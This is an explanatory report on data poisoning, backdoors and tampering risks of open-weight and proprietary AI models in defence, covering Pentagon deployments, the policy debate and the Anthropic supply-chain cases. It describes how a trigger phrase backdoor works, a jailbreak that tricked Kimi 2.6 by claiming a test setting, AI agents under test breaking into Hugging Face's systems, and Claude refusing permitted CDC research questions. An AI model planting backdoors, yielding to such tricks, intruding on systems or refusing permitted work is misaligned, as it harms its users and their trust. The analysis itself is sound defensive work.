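# Data poisoning and downstream manipulation of open-source AI models in defence

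## What open-weight and proprietary models are, and how militaries use them

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and alter. A proprietary model stays under its developer's control, and customers use it as a service or in an installation that the developer restricts. Armed forces use both kinds. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, launched a chatbot portal for its staff in December 2025 with Google's proprietary Gemini. In May 2026 it signed agreements for classified work with companies that sell proprietary models and with companies that release open-weight ones.

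A military that adopts a model relies on strangers who wrote its training text, and others may have changed the model's files after the developer published them. Either group could include an adversary. Analysts disagree about whether open-weight models are more exposed to such interference than proprietary ones, and their disagreement is hard to follow without a rough idea of what determines a model's behaviour.

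### Weights, training and backdoors

A language model produces text by running its input through a long series of arithmetic steps that use numbers called weights. Beam, an open-weight model from the American start-up Reflection AI, has 501 billion of them, according to CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models*. The weights are set through training rather than written by engineers. During training, the model predicts the next fragment of a passage, and software measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After enough repetitions, the model predicts well enough to answer questions or write code.

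Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. Mynavi News reported in *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026) that Beam was pre-trained on 23.8 trillion tokens (fragments of words) selected from web pages, public data and licensed datasets. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a much smaller dataset to change what it does. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) took a small model published by OpenAI and fine-tuned it for military work, using 1.6 million records from military documents and websites.

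Each training example changes a model's weights slightly, so anyone who supplies examples has some influence over the result. In data poisoning, an attacker places chosen examples in the training data to make the trained model misbehave in a particular way. The misbehaviour may be constant, such as a general bias against one source of information, or it may be a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

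Suppose a brigade headquarters uses a model to summarise field reports. An attacker has slipped reports containing the phrase "amber ferry" into the fine-tuning data, each paired with a summary that leaves out one enemy unit. The model learns to leave out the unit when the phrase appears. Its summaries are accurate for months, until a report containing the phrase arrives and the commander reads a summary with the unit missing. A tester who does not know this trigger phrase has no reason to try it. Anyone who holds the weights can also train the same backdoor into a model later, even if its original training data was clean.

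### Degrees of openness

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, classes a model as open if its weights are available. It places open models on a spectrum according to how much else the developer publishes about their data, code and development. Most models that a defence ministry could buy or download fall under one of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can alter them | What the military user can examine | Example |
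|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted proprietary service | The developer | The developer | Answers only | The public version of ChatGPT |
| Proprietary model in a government cloud | The developer, within an environment that the government has cleared | The developer, or the customer on the developer's terms | Answers, and whatever more the contract grants | Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal |
| Open-weight model | Anyone | Anyone | Answers and weights | Beam |
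| Fully open model | Anyone | Anyone | Answers, weights, training data and training code | OLMo, from the research institute Ai2 |

White-box access means having a model's weights rather than seeing only its answers. A government cloud protects the customer's data but does not by itself give the customer white-box access. A closed model hosted there still fits CSET's description, in which the developer prohibits, mediates or oversees any change to how the model works.

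Journalists and companies tend to call everything in the last two rows "open-source", as Deutscher (2026) does in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*. The term comes from ordinary software, where it means that a programmer can read the source code, change it and rebuild the program. Weights are more like the finished program than its source code. CSET also objects that some developers attach licence terms that fail the ten criteria for open-source software, and gives Meta's Llama 2 as an example.

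The Open Source Initiative, which maintains those criteria, has a separate definition for AI. Under it, everyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system, and the developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information" detailed enough for "a skilled person" to "build a substantially equivalent system". This information must fully describe all the training data, including its provenance and how it was selected and filtered, and list where to find any data that is public or for sale.

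An AI system can meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source without including all its training data. The initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* distinguishes data that anyone may reshare, which the developer must publish, from data that the developer cannot lawfully pass on, such as medical records, which the developer need only describe. Critics wanted every dataset published, for reproducibility and security. The initiative answered that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, because laws that allow training on data often forbid redistributing it. This leaves a gap in checking for poisoning, since a description of a dataset will not reveal a few planted examples in it. "Fully open" in the table is therefore a stricter label than "open-source" in the initiative's sense.

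Several well-known open-weight models fail to meet even the looser standard. When volunteers tested the definition, OLMo, Pythia and three other models passed. Llama 2, X's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because of missing components, unsuitable legal terms or both. The initiative says these results are not certifications. Reflection's Beam is also an open-weight model. It has a permissive licence, Apache 2.0, and comes with tools for customising and running it, but Turing Post, an AI newsletter, notes that Reflection has not published its complete pre-training materials.

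### From data collection to fielding

Interference can enter at every stage of a model's life, though different people have the opportunity at each.

Outsiders have the easiest access during data collection. Anyone can put up a web page, and a developer that gathers pages by the billion cannot read them all. This applies to both proprietary and open-weight models trained on web data. An insider at the developer, or at a firm that sells it data, can add files directly. Some training data now comes from other models. FitzGerald and colleagues had one language model summarise each military document, a second write questions and answers from it, and a third grade the results and discard or repair the poor ones. A doctored document, or a doctored model at any step, could affect the final records.

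During training, the people best placed to tamper with a model are insiders who choose the mixture of data, write the training code or set the tasks by which the model improves, and they have a lot of material to tamper with. Beam's reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software grades the attempts, lasted four weeks and used nearly a million training environments, according to Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026). Deutscher reports that Reflection built a system that returns the training run to an earlier point when it detects certain errors in the data. The system's stated purpose is to catch faults that lower the model's quality, but an attacker would presumably try to write examples that do not look like faults.

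A proprietary developer keeps the weights and gives customers access to the model, while an open-weight developer uploads the files to a public repository, most often Hugging Face. Beam appeared there in a standard edition and several compressed ones. Anyone who then adapts, repackages, redistributes or operates the model is a downstream user, and any downstream user can upload an altered version. Most altered versions are harmless and many are useful. A tampered copy is one that someone has altered to do harm, and its name may be very close to the original's. CSET points out that a developer cannot close a model once it is open, and so cannot recall it if someone finds a fault.

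In defence, a contractor usually then adapts the open-weight model, using more outside parts than the finished product's name suggests. EdgeRunner 20B, for example, is built on OpenAI's weights. Its makers converted those weights to a different number format for training and compressed them again afterwards with an Nvidia tool. To mark the model's answers on military tests, they used another company's adaptation of Meta's Llama 3.3. Any of these parts could introduce a fault that the contractor did not make. With a proprietary model, the developer carries out or supervises the fine-tuning, so fewer people handle the weights and fewer people outside the company can check them.

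When an operator fields a model, they connect it to documents, networks and other software, and anyone who controls those connections can influence the model's output without touching its weights. The EdgeRunner software, for instance, looks up passages in files that the user selects and feeds them to the model with the question, so a forged file can mislead a sound model. Use in the field can also produce data for further training. In June 2026 the defence software company Palantir launched an engine for adapting Nvidia's open models inside classified and other sensitive government environments. Edwards (2026), in *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies*, reports that the engine collects records of how people use a model to train it further. Palantir says that the engine isolates each customer's data and keeps everything auditable, but an insider who can influence the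 usage records can still affect the next version of the model.

### Current use in the US armed forces

The most widespread military use is office work with proprietary models. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal went live in December 2025 with Gemini, for a workforce of more than three million military members, civilians and contractors. It had almost 1.7 million users by early July 2026, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a version of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok joined the portal on 31 August 2026; Anthropic's Claude did not, because of a dispute over limits on military use. All three models on the portal are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. The Pentagon says it intends ChatGPT for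 planning, policy, logistics and administration.

The agreements of 1 May 2026 concern more sensitive networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* covers Impact Levels 6 and 7 and names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some accounts, such as Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026), count seven companies because the department added Oracle later that day, as Breaking Defense (2026) explained in an update. Troops already use AI for planning, logistics and targeting, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*. In the same article, newer suppliers say the military now brings them onto secret and top-secret systems in under three months, down from 18 months or more. The shorter process leaves much less time to examine what they supply.

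Two of the eight companies either offered open-weight models or promised one. TechSpot reported that Nvidia's agreement centres on Nemotron, its family of open models for software agents that carry out multi-step tasks. Nvidia has since announced a new generation, and Mint's *Nvidia launches Nemotron 4 as Jensen Huang returns as CEO* puts the first release in early 2027.

Reflection had not released a model when it signed. It unveiled Beam on 5 October 2026, and the weights went up on Hugging Face on 16 October, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. The Pentagon therefore chose Reflection five months before outsiders could download its model. Neither the May announcement nor the reports of Beam's release mention a military unit running it. More generally, an agreement to deploy a company's technology does not show which model ended up on which network. The Office of Senator Warren's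 *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) objects that the department has not told Congress or the public how it uses these tools.

Small open-weight models also appeal to militaries because they run without a connection. OpenAI published two on 5 August 2025, its first since GPT-2 (Goldman, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, 2025). By that November, *WIRED* was describing strong interest in them among the US military and its contractors, who saw a prospect of secure, offline systems they could customise (summarised in CSET's *OpenAI’s Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military*, 2025). FitzGerald and colleagues, who work for the company that makes EdgeRunner, argue that running a model on a laptop avoids two problems: in war an enemy may destroy the data centre or cut the link to it, and even in peacetime security rules keep classified material off public networks.

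The evidence that EdgeRunner 20B matches OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 on military tasks is weaker than the title of its developer's paper suggests. The company compared the two models on four sets of military questions, at three settings for how much the models reason before answering. EdgeRunner won three of the twelve comparisons, lost two and tied seven. But the cyber operations test has only 142 questions, so a tie on it is weak evidence of equality. At the medium setting, EdgeRunner made 39% more errors than GPT-5 on that test, and the result still counted as a tie. The company also wrote the tests itself and keeps them private, though it offers to let US military staff audit them. The paper reports no use of the model in the field.

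CSET observed during the Biden administration that open models from American companies were available to adversaries as well as allies, and that developers in China, France and the United Arab Emirates were releasing capable open models of their own. It also thought governments might find open models too unreliable for military or intelligence work and choose closed ones for more control over pre-training. The Pentagon has since allowed for the use of both.

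## Three views on open-weight models in defence

The Pentagon's choice to buy both kinds of model did not settle which is safer. Americans debated open weights publicly in July 2026, after reports that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of technology companies responded with an open letter. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces the letter and lists its signatories. Lichtenberg (2026) reported 25 signatories when Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared the letter on X. There were 77 by 27 July, according to PPC Land, and more than 270 by 3 August.

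Google and OpenAI signed over the first weekend although both offer mostly closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out. Anthropic was the only leading developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply on 27 July. Of the eight companies with agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks, all except Oracle signed, if Amazon's signature counts for its cloud arm.

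Neither the letter nor Amodei's reply mentions data poisoning or discusses what a military should buy. The case against open weights in defence therefore draws mostly on writing about criminal misuse or company security. The other two views have advocates who wrote directly about armed forces.

### Open weights add risks that a military should avoid

A military that buys a proprietary model can hold one company to account for the files it runs, but nobody vouches for every copy of an open-weight model. The signatories of the July letter accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace. In IT Brew's *Are open-source and open-weight AI models worth the risk?*, Victor Wieczorek of the security firm GuidePoint Security says attackers slip malicious code into the repositories that distribute open models, and engineers are under too much pressure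 to look for it.

Even an unaltered copy of an open-weight model may deserve little trust. F5 Labs, the research arm of a network-security company, studied Chinese open-weight models and complained that most developers do not disclose their training data, that nobody guarantees the integrity of the training process, and that a developer may have fine-tuned a model for undisclosed reasons. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* quotes these complaints and F5's remark that Western open-weight models have security limitations too.

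The developer also loses oversight of the model once it runs on other people's computers. In the reply that Anthropic published, Amodei wrote that open-weight models may carry a higher risk than closed ones because it is very difficult to put guardrails on them or monitor their use, and because nobody can withdraw the weights after release. A company that hosts its own model can do all of these things. For example, when Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, it banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

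Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards become "effectively meaningless" when a company lets customers take a model and do what they like with it, instead of controlling how they use it. The security company Mindgard got Kimi 2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, to produce bomb-making instructions after telling it that it was running in a test environment. Proprietary models are open to similar tricks, but someone running Kimi privately can trick it without its developer finding out.

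The more pressing worry for a military is a fault discovered after the model is in service. Suppose the developer of the model at the brigade headquarters learns that the phrase "amber ferry" makes the model leave an enemy unit out of its summaries. If the developer runs the model as a service, it can replace it for every customer the same day, but if it has published the weights, it can only issue a warning, and the headquarters remains exposed until somebody reads the warning and changes the files on its laptops. Units that chose an open-weight model because it works without a connection may be among the last to receive the warning.

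An enemy can also download any open-weight model a military is known to use. It can then feed forged reports to its own copy and adjust them until one produces the wrong summary, without the developer seeing the attempts. To test forgeries on a proprietary model, the enemy must use the developer's public service, where the developer can keep records and close accounts. The enemy may have no access to the version on a classified network.

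On this reasoning, a defence ministry should prefer a model whose developer holds every copy, can see how customers use it and can withdraw it. Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, made the general claim that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. Academic researchers accept several of the premises. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Pelrine, Ghosh and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Dan Hendrycks, write that people can modify open-weight models arbitrarily, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly. They add that there is little research on safety tools made for such models. They also credit open weights with allowing more outside research and testing, which is a large part of the opposing case.

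Amodei does not tell anyone to avoid open weights, and he says Anthropic has never asked for a ban. He calls open-weight models that lack dangerous capabilities "a public good". His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and gain permanent military superiority. He thinks openness is irrelevant to that danger, because the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. He wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed, and would use the results to judge whether open weights add risk.

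He thinks the letter's signatories take for granted that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He considers the opposite at least as likely. In biology, for instance, he fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to build even in the best case.

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it gains when customers distrust open ones. Patrick McSpadden, a retired US Air Force intelligence officer, suggested in *Stars and Stripes* in July 2026 that Anthropic may favour tighter limits because they would reduce competition and leave it with more control. Amodei denies this motive, writing that a ban on Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal". Anthropic also currently has less to gain from military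 customers than its rivals do, because its dispute with the Pentagon keeps Claude off the GenAI.mil portal. GuidePoint, F5 and Mindgard have an interest too, since they sell security to organisations that might run open models.

### Open weights are the safer choice

Advocates of open weights also start from the fact that the user holds the model, but they see it as a protection. Dahlgren (2024) examined what this could mean for the US military in *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Some legislators wanted to limit the release of weights at the time, and he thought they had overlooked how such limits might harm the Pentagon as a customer.

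His main comparison is with aircraft maintenance. If a manufacturer keeps a helicopter's technical data to itself, other firms struggle to service the helicopter, and the armed forces depend on that manufacturer for as long as they fly it. The armed forces have therefore begun to demand the data when they buy. In the Future Long-Range Assault Aircraft programme, worth nearly $70 billion, one bid was $3.6 billion lower than the winner's but did not fully meet the US Army's requirements for a modular, open design. The Army rejected it and chose a supplier that offered full access to the technical data needed for maintenance.

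Dahlgren argues that weights matter to an AI system in the same way. A model may need retuning as its operating environment changes, sometimes with government data, and a contractor will find that hard without the weights. With an open-weight model, the Pentagon can invite several contractors to compete for the work. The developer of a proprietary model is unlikely to give its weights to a rival, and the Pentagon might have to certify both the developer and the firm that built the application before either could change anything. An open alternative also gives bargaining power to a buyer who ends up choosing a proprietary model.

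This argument is largely about cost and dependence, but it also concerns security. Dahlgren notes that some closed models' performance has drifted over time, and that access to the weights would help contractors find out why. He also worries about having too few suppliers, because training a large model takes enormous datasets, expensive chips and scarce staff, all of which favour big companies. He points to shipbuilding and aerospace, where firms merged and defence procurement became slower and lost capacity.

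Holding the weights also lets a military run the model on its own machines. Dahlgren argues that the Pentagon could then set up a model in a closed environment without certifying an outside developer, and vendors could add classified or specialised information to it there. He cites ordinary open-source software as a precedent, since Linux-derived operating systems already run on Army smartphones, Navy warships and the Space Force's missile-warning satellites. McSpadden makes a similar case from an officer's point of view. A unit can optimise an open model to work offline and adapt it to a particular mission, and Air Force and Space Force software teams can build tools for operators without waiting for a company to take an interest in military needs.

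Huang applies this reasoning even to models from China. In Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), he calls it a "misconception" that a downloaded Chinese model creates a "backdoor" to Beijing, because a company can customise the model and control its access inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what software can reach. He seems to use "backdoor" to mean a channel through which Beijing could reach the user's data or systems, but hidden behaviour trained into the weights can work without such a channel.

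The signatories of the July letter base more of their case on outside scrutiny. They argue that a closed model can fail, be breached or be misused without outsiders being able to detect it. When the weights are public, a broad community of researchers can examine how the model behaves, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. The signatories say transparency has proved more secure than secrecy in open-source software, and they expect the same in AI. Dahlgren says more cautiously that access to weights "might" make vulnerabilities easier to detect. Mazin Gilbert, who directs the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, acknowledges that everyone, including attackers, can see the flaws in an open model, but told Cybernews that this also allows people to fix them.

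Advocates also worry about countries relying on a handful of closed models. If everything becomes "one single model, one single point of attack", Huang told Axios, the world is much more vulnerable. They often cite the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the company's systems. Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with leading American models, but their safety guardrails blocked the work, so it used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. A military cyber unit that depended on a single hosted model could lose its help in the middle of an attack if guardrails blocked its work in the same way. Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited* describes how Nvidia recruited 36 other companies after the attack to an alliance that shares models and security tools which defenders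 can inspect, modify and run themselves.

Advocates conclude that a military is safer with a model it can examine, repair and keep running than with one it must take on trust. Most allow exceptions. McSpadden thinks some work involving sensitive intelligence sources, advanced weapons or strategic planning will still need tightly controlled proprietary systems, and he judges both kinds of model by the operational advantage they give. Dahlgren calls his own evidence preliminary and reports the opposing claim that published weights help adversaries advance their AI. He asks for further analysis of how open models would affect supply chain security, and he urged the Pentagon to collect data on where it uses open models.

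Several of the most vocal advocates of open-weight models stand to profit from them. Nvidia sells chips, and Huang told Axios that "Free AI should be great for chips." The company also publishes the Nemotron models and expects to buy Hugging Face, the main site for distributing open weights, for $12.93 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers that customers use to run models. The signatories also include EdgeRunner, which builds its military product on open weights, and the defence suppliers Palantir, Scale and Defense Unicorns. Google's and OpenAI's interests are less clear, because they earn their money mainly from closed models but also publish some open-weight ones.

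### Openness is the wrong dividing line

Some critics think a ministry should not start by asking whether to use open or proprietary models. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) doubt that any commercial foundation model (a general-purpose model such as the one behind ChatGPT) is secure enough for military use. Khlaaf and West work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry, and Whittaker leads the messaging service Signal. Their paper covers intelligence, surveillance and target selection, where a wrong answer can kill civilians.

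Khlaaf and colleagues argue first that keeping weights secret protects a model less than people think. An adversary who can only query a model may still be able to determine whether a particular record was in its training data, recover some of that data, or train an imitation on its answers. Companies offer their proprietary models to the public and militaries adapt those same models, so an enemy can study the model underlying a military system without having its weights. For this reason, they regard limits on the release of weights as a distraction.

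Their second argument is about how companies make these models. Poisoned web pages and dishonest insiders, including people who grade a model's answers during training, threaten both open and proprietary models. Some attacks use no false data and instead change the order in which a model receives its training examples, which can affect what it learns. They argue that a military remains exposed even if it fine-tunes the finished model or adds guardrails, because researchers keep finding inputs that defeat such protections.

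Armed forces normally require traceability in these circumstances, meaning a record of everything that went into a system during its development and manufacture. Khlaaf and colleagues call it a core requirement for military and safety-critical equipment, because without it nobody can show that each stage was free of tampering. Commercial models lack such a record because their data comes from unknown sources and the buyer cannot trace the labour behind it. Khlaaf and colleagues quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who said that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases". The Pentagon's agreements of May 2026 conflicted with that advice.

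Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that it may be necessary to insulate military AI from commercial models altogether. They ask governments to make traceability mandatory and to assess whether militaries could develop models without building on commercial ones. They do not present insulation as a complete solution, because a model used only by the military would still make mistakes, and an adversary who could observe its answers might still extract information from it. They also want personal data kept out of the training of commercial models, because an enemy could use a model trained on such data to identify and track people. Neither of their organisations sells AI models, although West and Whittaker are long-standing critics of the industry's power.

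Microsoft and Nvidia also write that "weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk", but they do not advise against using commercial models. Their joint guidance was published in October 2026 and reported by Help Net Security. The risk depends on the model, what the organisation uses it for and the safeguards around it. The same weights could summarise public news reports for an analyst who checks every summary, or issue orders to a supply network without human review. A backdoor would matter far more in the second case, whether or not the weights were public.

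According to the guidance, openness does change who has to provide the protection. A closed model often comes with guardrails and security monitoring from its provider. An open-weight model often arrives as bare files, so the user must supply these protections, and anyone who holds the files can alter or remove the model's safety behaviour. Microsoft and Nvidia recommend layers of control that an organisation can update quickly, including filters on inputs and outputs, limits on who may use the model and how often, and human oversight. They also advise checking that the files match those the developer published. Because earlier checks cannot remove every problem, they want users to keep watching for altered versions and newly reported vulnerabilities once the model is running.

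The guidance is written for businesses, so a defence ministry would have to adapt it. The two companies have also grouped the risks that apply to both kinds of model into five categories, divided into 30 types. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis now uses their scheme in an index that compares the safety of open-weight and proprietary models. The index tests how models respond to harmful and legitimate requests, so it is probably better at assessing safeguards than at finding a backdoor whose trigger the testers don't know.

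Both companies have reasons to favour an approach that treats the risks as manageable. Microsoft sells cloud services and security products, and Nvidia's chips run both open and closed models. Both also signed the July letter, which makes stronger claims for openness than the guidance does. The signatories suggested that openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety, whereas under the guidance safety still depends on work by each user.

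Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, reaches a related position by asking whom the user has to trust. The user of a hosted model must trust the provider to handle data properly and return honest answers. Someone who runs a model locally does not have to send data to a provider, which Rescorla considers somewhat safer, but the model may still behave maliciously if an untrustworthy party trained it. He proposes ensuring that trusted providers offer both hosted and open-weight models. Compared with Microsoft and Nvidia, he is therefore more concerned with who made the model, and unlike Khlaaf and colleagues, he thinks a commercial provider can earn enough trust.

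These positions would lead to different decisions about the same purchase. Suppose a ministry wants to put one of Nvidia's Nemotron models on a classified network. Under Khlaaf and colleagues' reasoning, the ministry would need a full record of the data and labour behind the model, and would probably keep it off the network if Nvidia could not provide one. Microsoft and Nvidia's approach would allow the purchase once the ministry had verified the files, tested the model for the particular job and restricted what it could do. Each approach would give much the same answer for a proprietary model, except that the developer might supply some of the controls.

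### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions of fact.

1. **How much protection does a responsible owner give?** Opponents of open weights value a company that can monitor, repair and withdraw its model. Advocates see the same company as a single point of failure, and Rescorla would want to know who the owner is before trusting either kind of model.

2. **Does openness make it easier to poison the training data?** If attackers get in mainly through public web pages, a developer that keeps its weights secret is exposed in the same way as one that publishes them. Khlaaf and colleagues think this is largely the case.

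3. **How much harm can someone do to a model after its release?** The worry that nobody vouches for every copy has most force if tampering is cheap and hard to notice. It has less if a military can reliably obtain the developer's own files and keep them unchanged.

4. **Can outsiders find a backdoor by examining what a developer publishes?** The signatories of the July letter need scrutiny of this kind to work. Most open-weight developers publish weights without training data, so it matters both what the weights can reveal by themselves and how much the data would add.

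5. **Can a military contain a compromised model?** Huang relies on sandboxes, and Microsoft and Nvidia on layers of control around the model. Khlaaf and colleagues fear that a commercial model may endanger the military systems connected to it whatever its users add.

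## What ownership and country of origin change

The protection a responsible owner provides depends on where the model runs. Once a copy is on a customer's closed network, the developer loses most of its power to monitor, repair or withdraw the model, even if it still owns the weights. The table compares four arrangements and assumes that the military runs any open-weight model on its own machines.

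| | Proprietary service | Proprietary weights in a government cloud | Domestic open-weight model | Foreign open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the weights | The developer | The developer | The developer, under a licence that lets anyone keep a copy | The developer, under the same kind of licence |
| Who can alter the copy in use | The developer | The developer, by supplying a replacement that the customer agrees to install | The military or its contractor | The military or its contractor |
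| Who can withdraw it | The developer, at once | The customer; the developer can refuse to supply new versions | The military | The military |
| Who sees the queries | The developer | The customer, and others if the contract allows | The military | The military, unless a contractor sends queries to the developer's own service |
| Who answers for defects | The developer, under its contract | The developer or the main contractor | The contractor that supplied it, or nobody if a unit downloaded it | The same, with little hope of a remedy against the developer |
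| Which state can compel the developer | Its home state | Its home state | The military's own state | A foreign state |

The entries for a government cloud are based on Claude Gov, the version of Anthropic's Claude made for national security customers. A lawsuit put an unusual amount of detail about it on the public record.

### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025. Anthropic's terms always barred two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. At first, the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem. It granted the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions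 for Summary Judgment* (2026). During talks in autumn 2025 about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, said that no supplier should have a veto over military operations. On 24 February 2026 he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop all business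 with the company. Formal designations under two statutes followed on 3 March.

The department's justification was partly technical. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He argued that the department would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors.

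The evidence in the California case contradicted the first of these fears. Anthropic cannot reach, alter or shut down a copy of Claude that the department has deployed, and it cannot see the department's prompts. The copy does not change by itself. A new version is a separate model, which cloud providers and the department test before operational use. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing the disputed limits. The government offered nothing to rebut this, dropped its claim that Anthropic had continuing access, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

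On 27 August the court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It held that the government had punished the company for public criticism, that the first statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns sabotage by an adversary, and that Anthropic was not one. The judge also found the government's conduct hard to reconcile with real fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had told Anthropic's chief executive in an email about contract language that "we are very close here". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

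Hidden behaviour is harder to rule out than remote control. The judge noted that the government had not explained why its own testing would miss a hidden bias. One possible explanation, which the government did not put in its record, is that testers could approve the brigade's summariser because they don't know that "amber ferry" is a trigger. But that difficulty applies to every supplier's model, so it gave no reason to single out Anthropic.

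A second court reached the opposite result under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld that designation by two votes to one. The act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training as manipulation, because Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse certain tasks, and considered the company's motive irrelevant. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that the majority found a risk even if Anthropic could not touch the model after delivery.

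The facts behind that finding were thin. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California appears to have considered the same two incidents. By its account, Claude refused questions at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the other incident, the court said, an Anthropic executive had raised a question about the operation with a software vendor, and Anthropic later confirmed to the department that it had no objection. The dissenting appeals judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson,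 would have required malicious intent under both statutes.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. A week later, seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the designation would discourage companies from building safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such petitions usually fail, but *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) rates this one's chances as better than most, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it. A permanent injunction blocks the first designation, but the second remains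 in force, so the Pentagon can still direct contractors to remove Claude from its work.

For a military choosing between kinds of model, the two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because neither depends on Anthropic controlling Claude from a distance. Anthropic influenced Claude by training it before delivery, and the developer of an open-weight model has the same influence. But the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention needed Anthropic's help to stop the refusals, whereas a contractor holding open weights could have tried to remove them through further training. Under a permissive licence like Beam's, there would also have been no limits on use to dispute.

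The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* supports the government and argues that a vendor's ability to withhold, alter or attach conditions to critical technology creates an operational risk even without any intent to sabotage. This objection is sound for a hosted service but weaker for an installed copy such as Claude Gov, because the vendor cannot take back the current version, though it can refuse to supply future ones.

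In the end the customer withdrew the model. The Pentagon gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with a handover. Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers by 10 September and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also reports his claim that users of Maven, the military's targeting and intelligence software, preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. Michael, who wrote the memorandum against Anthropic, gave no test results for this claim.

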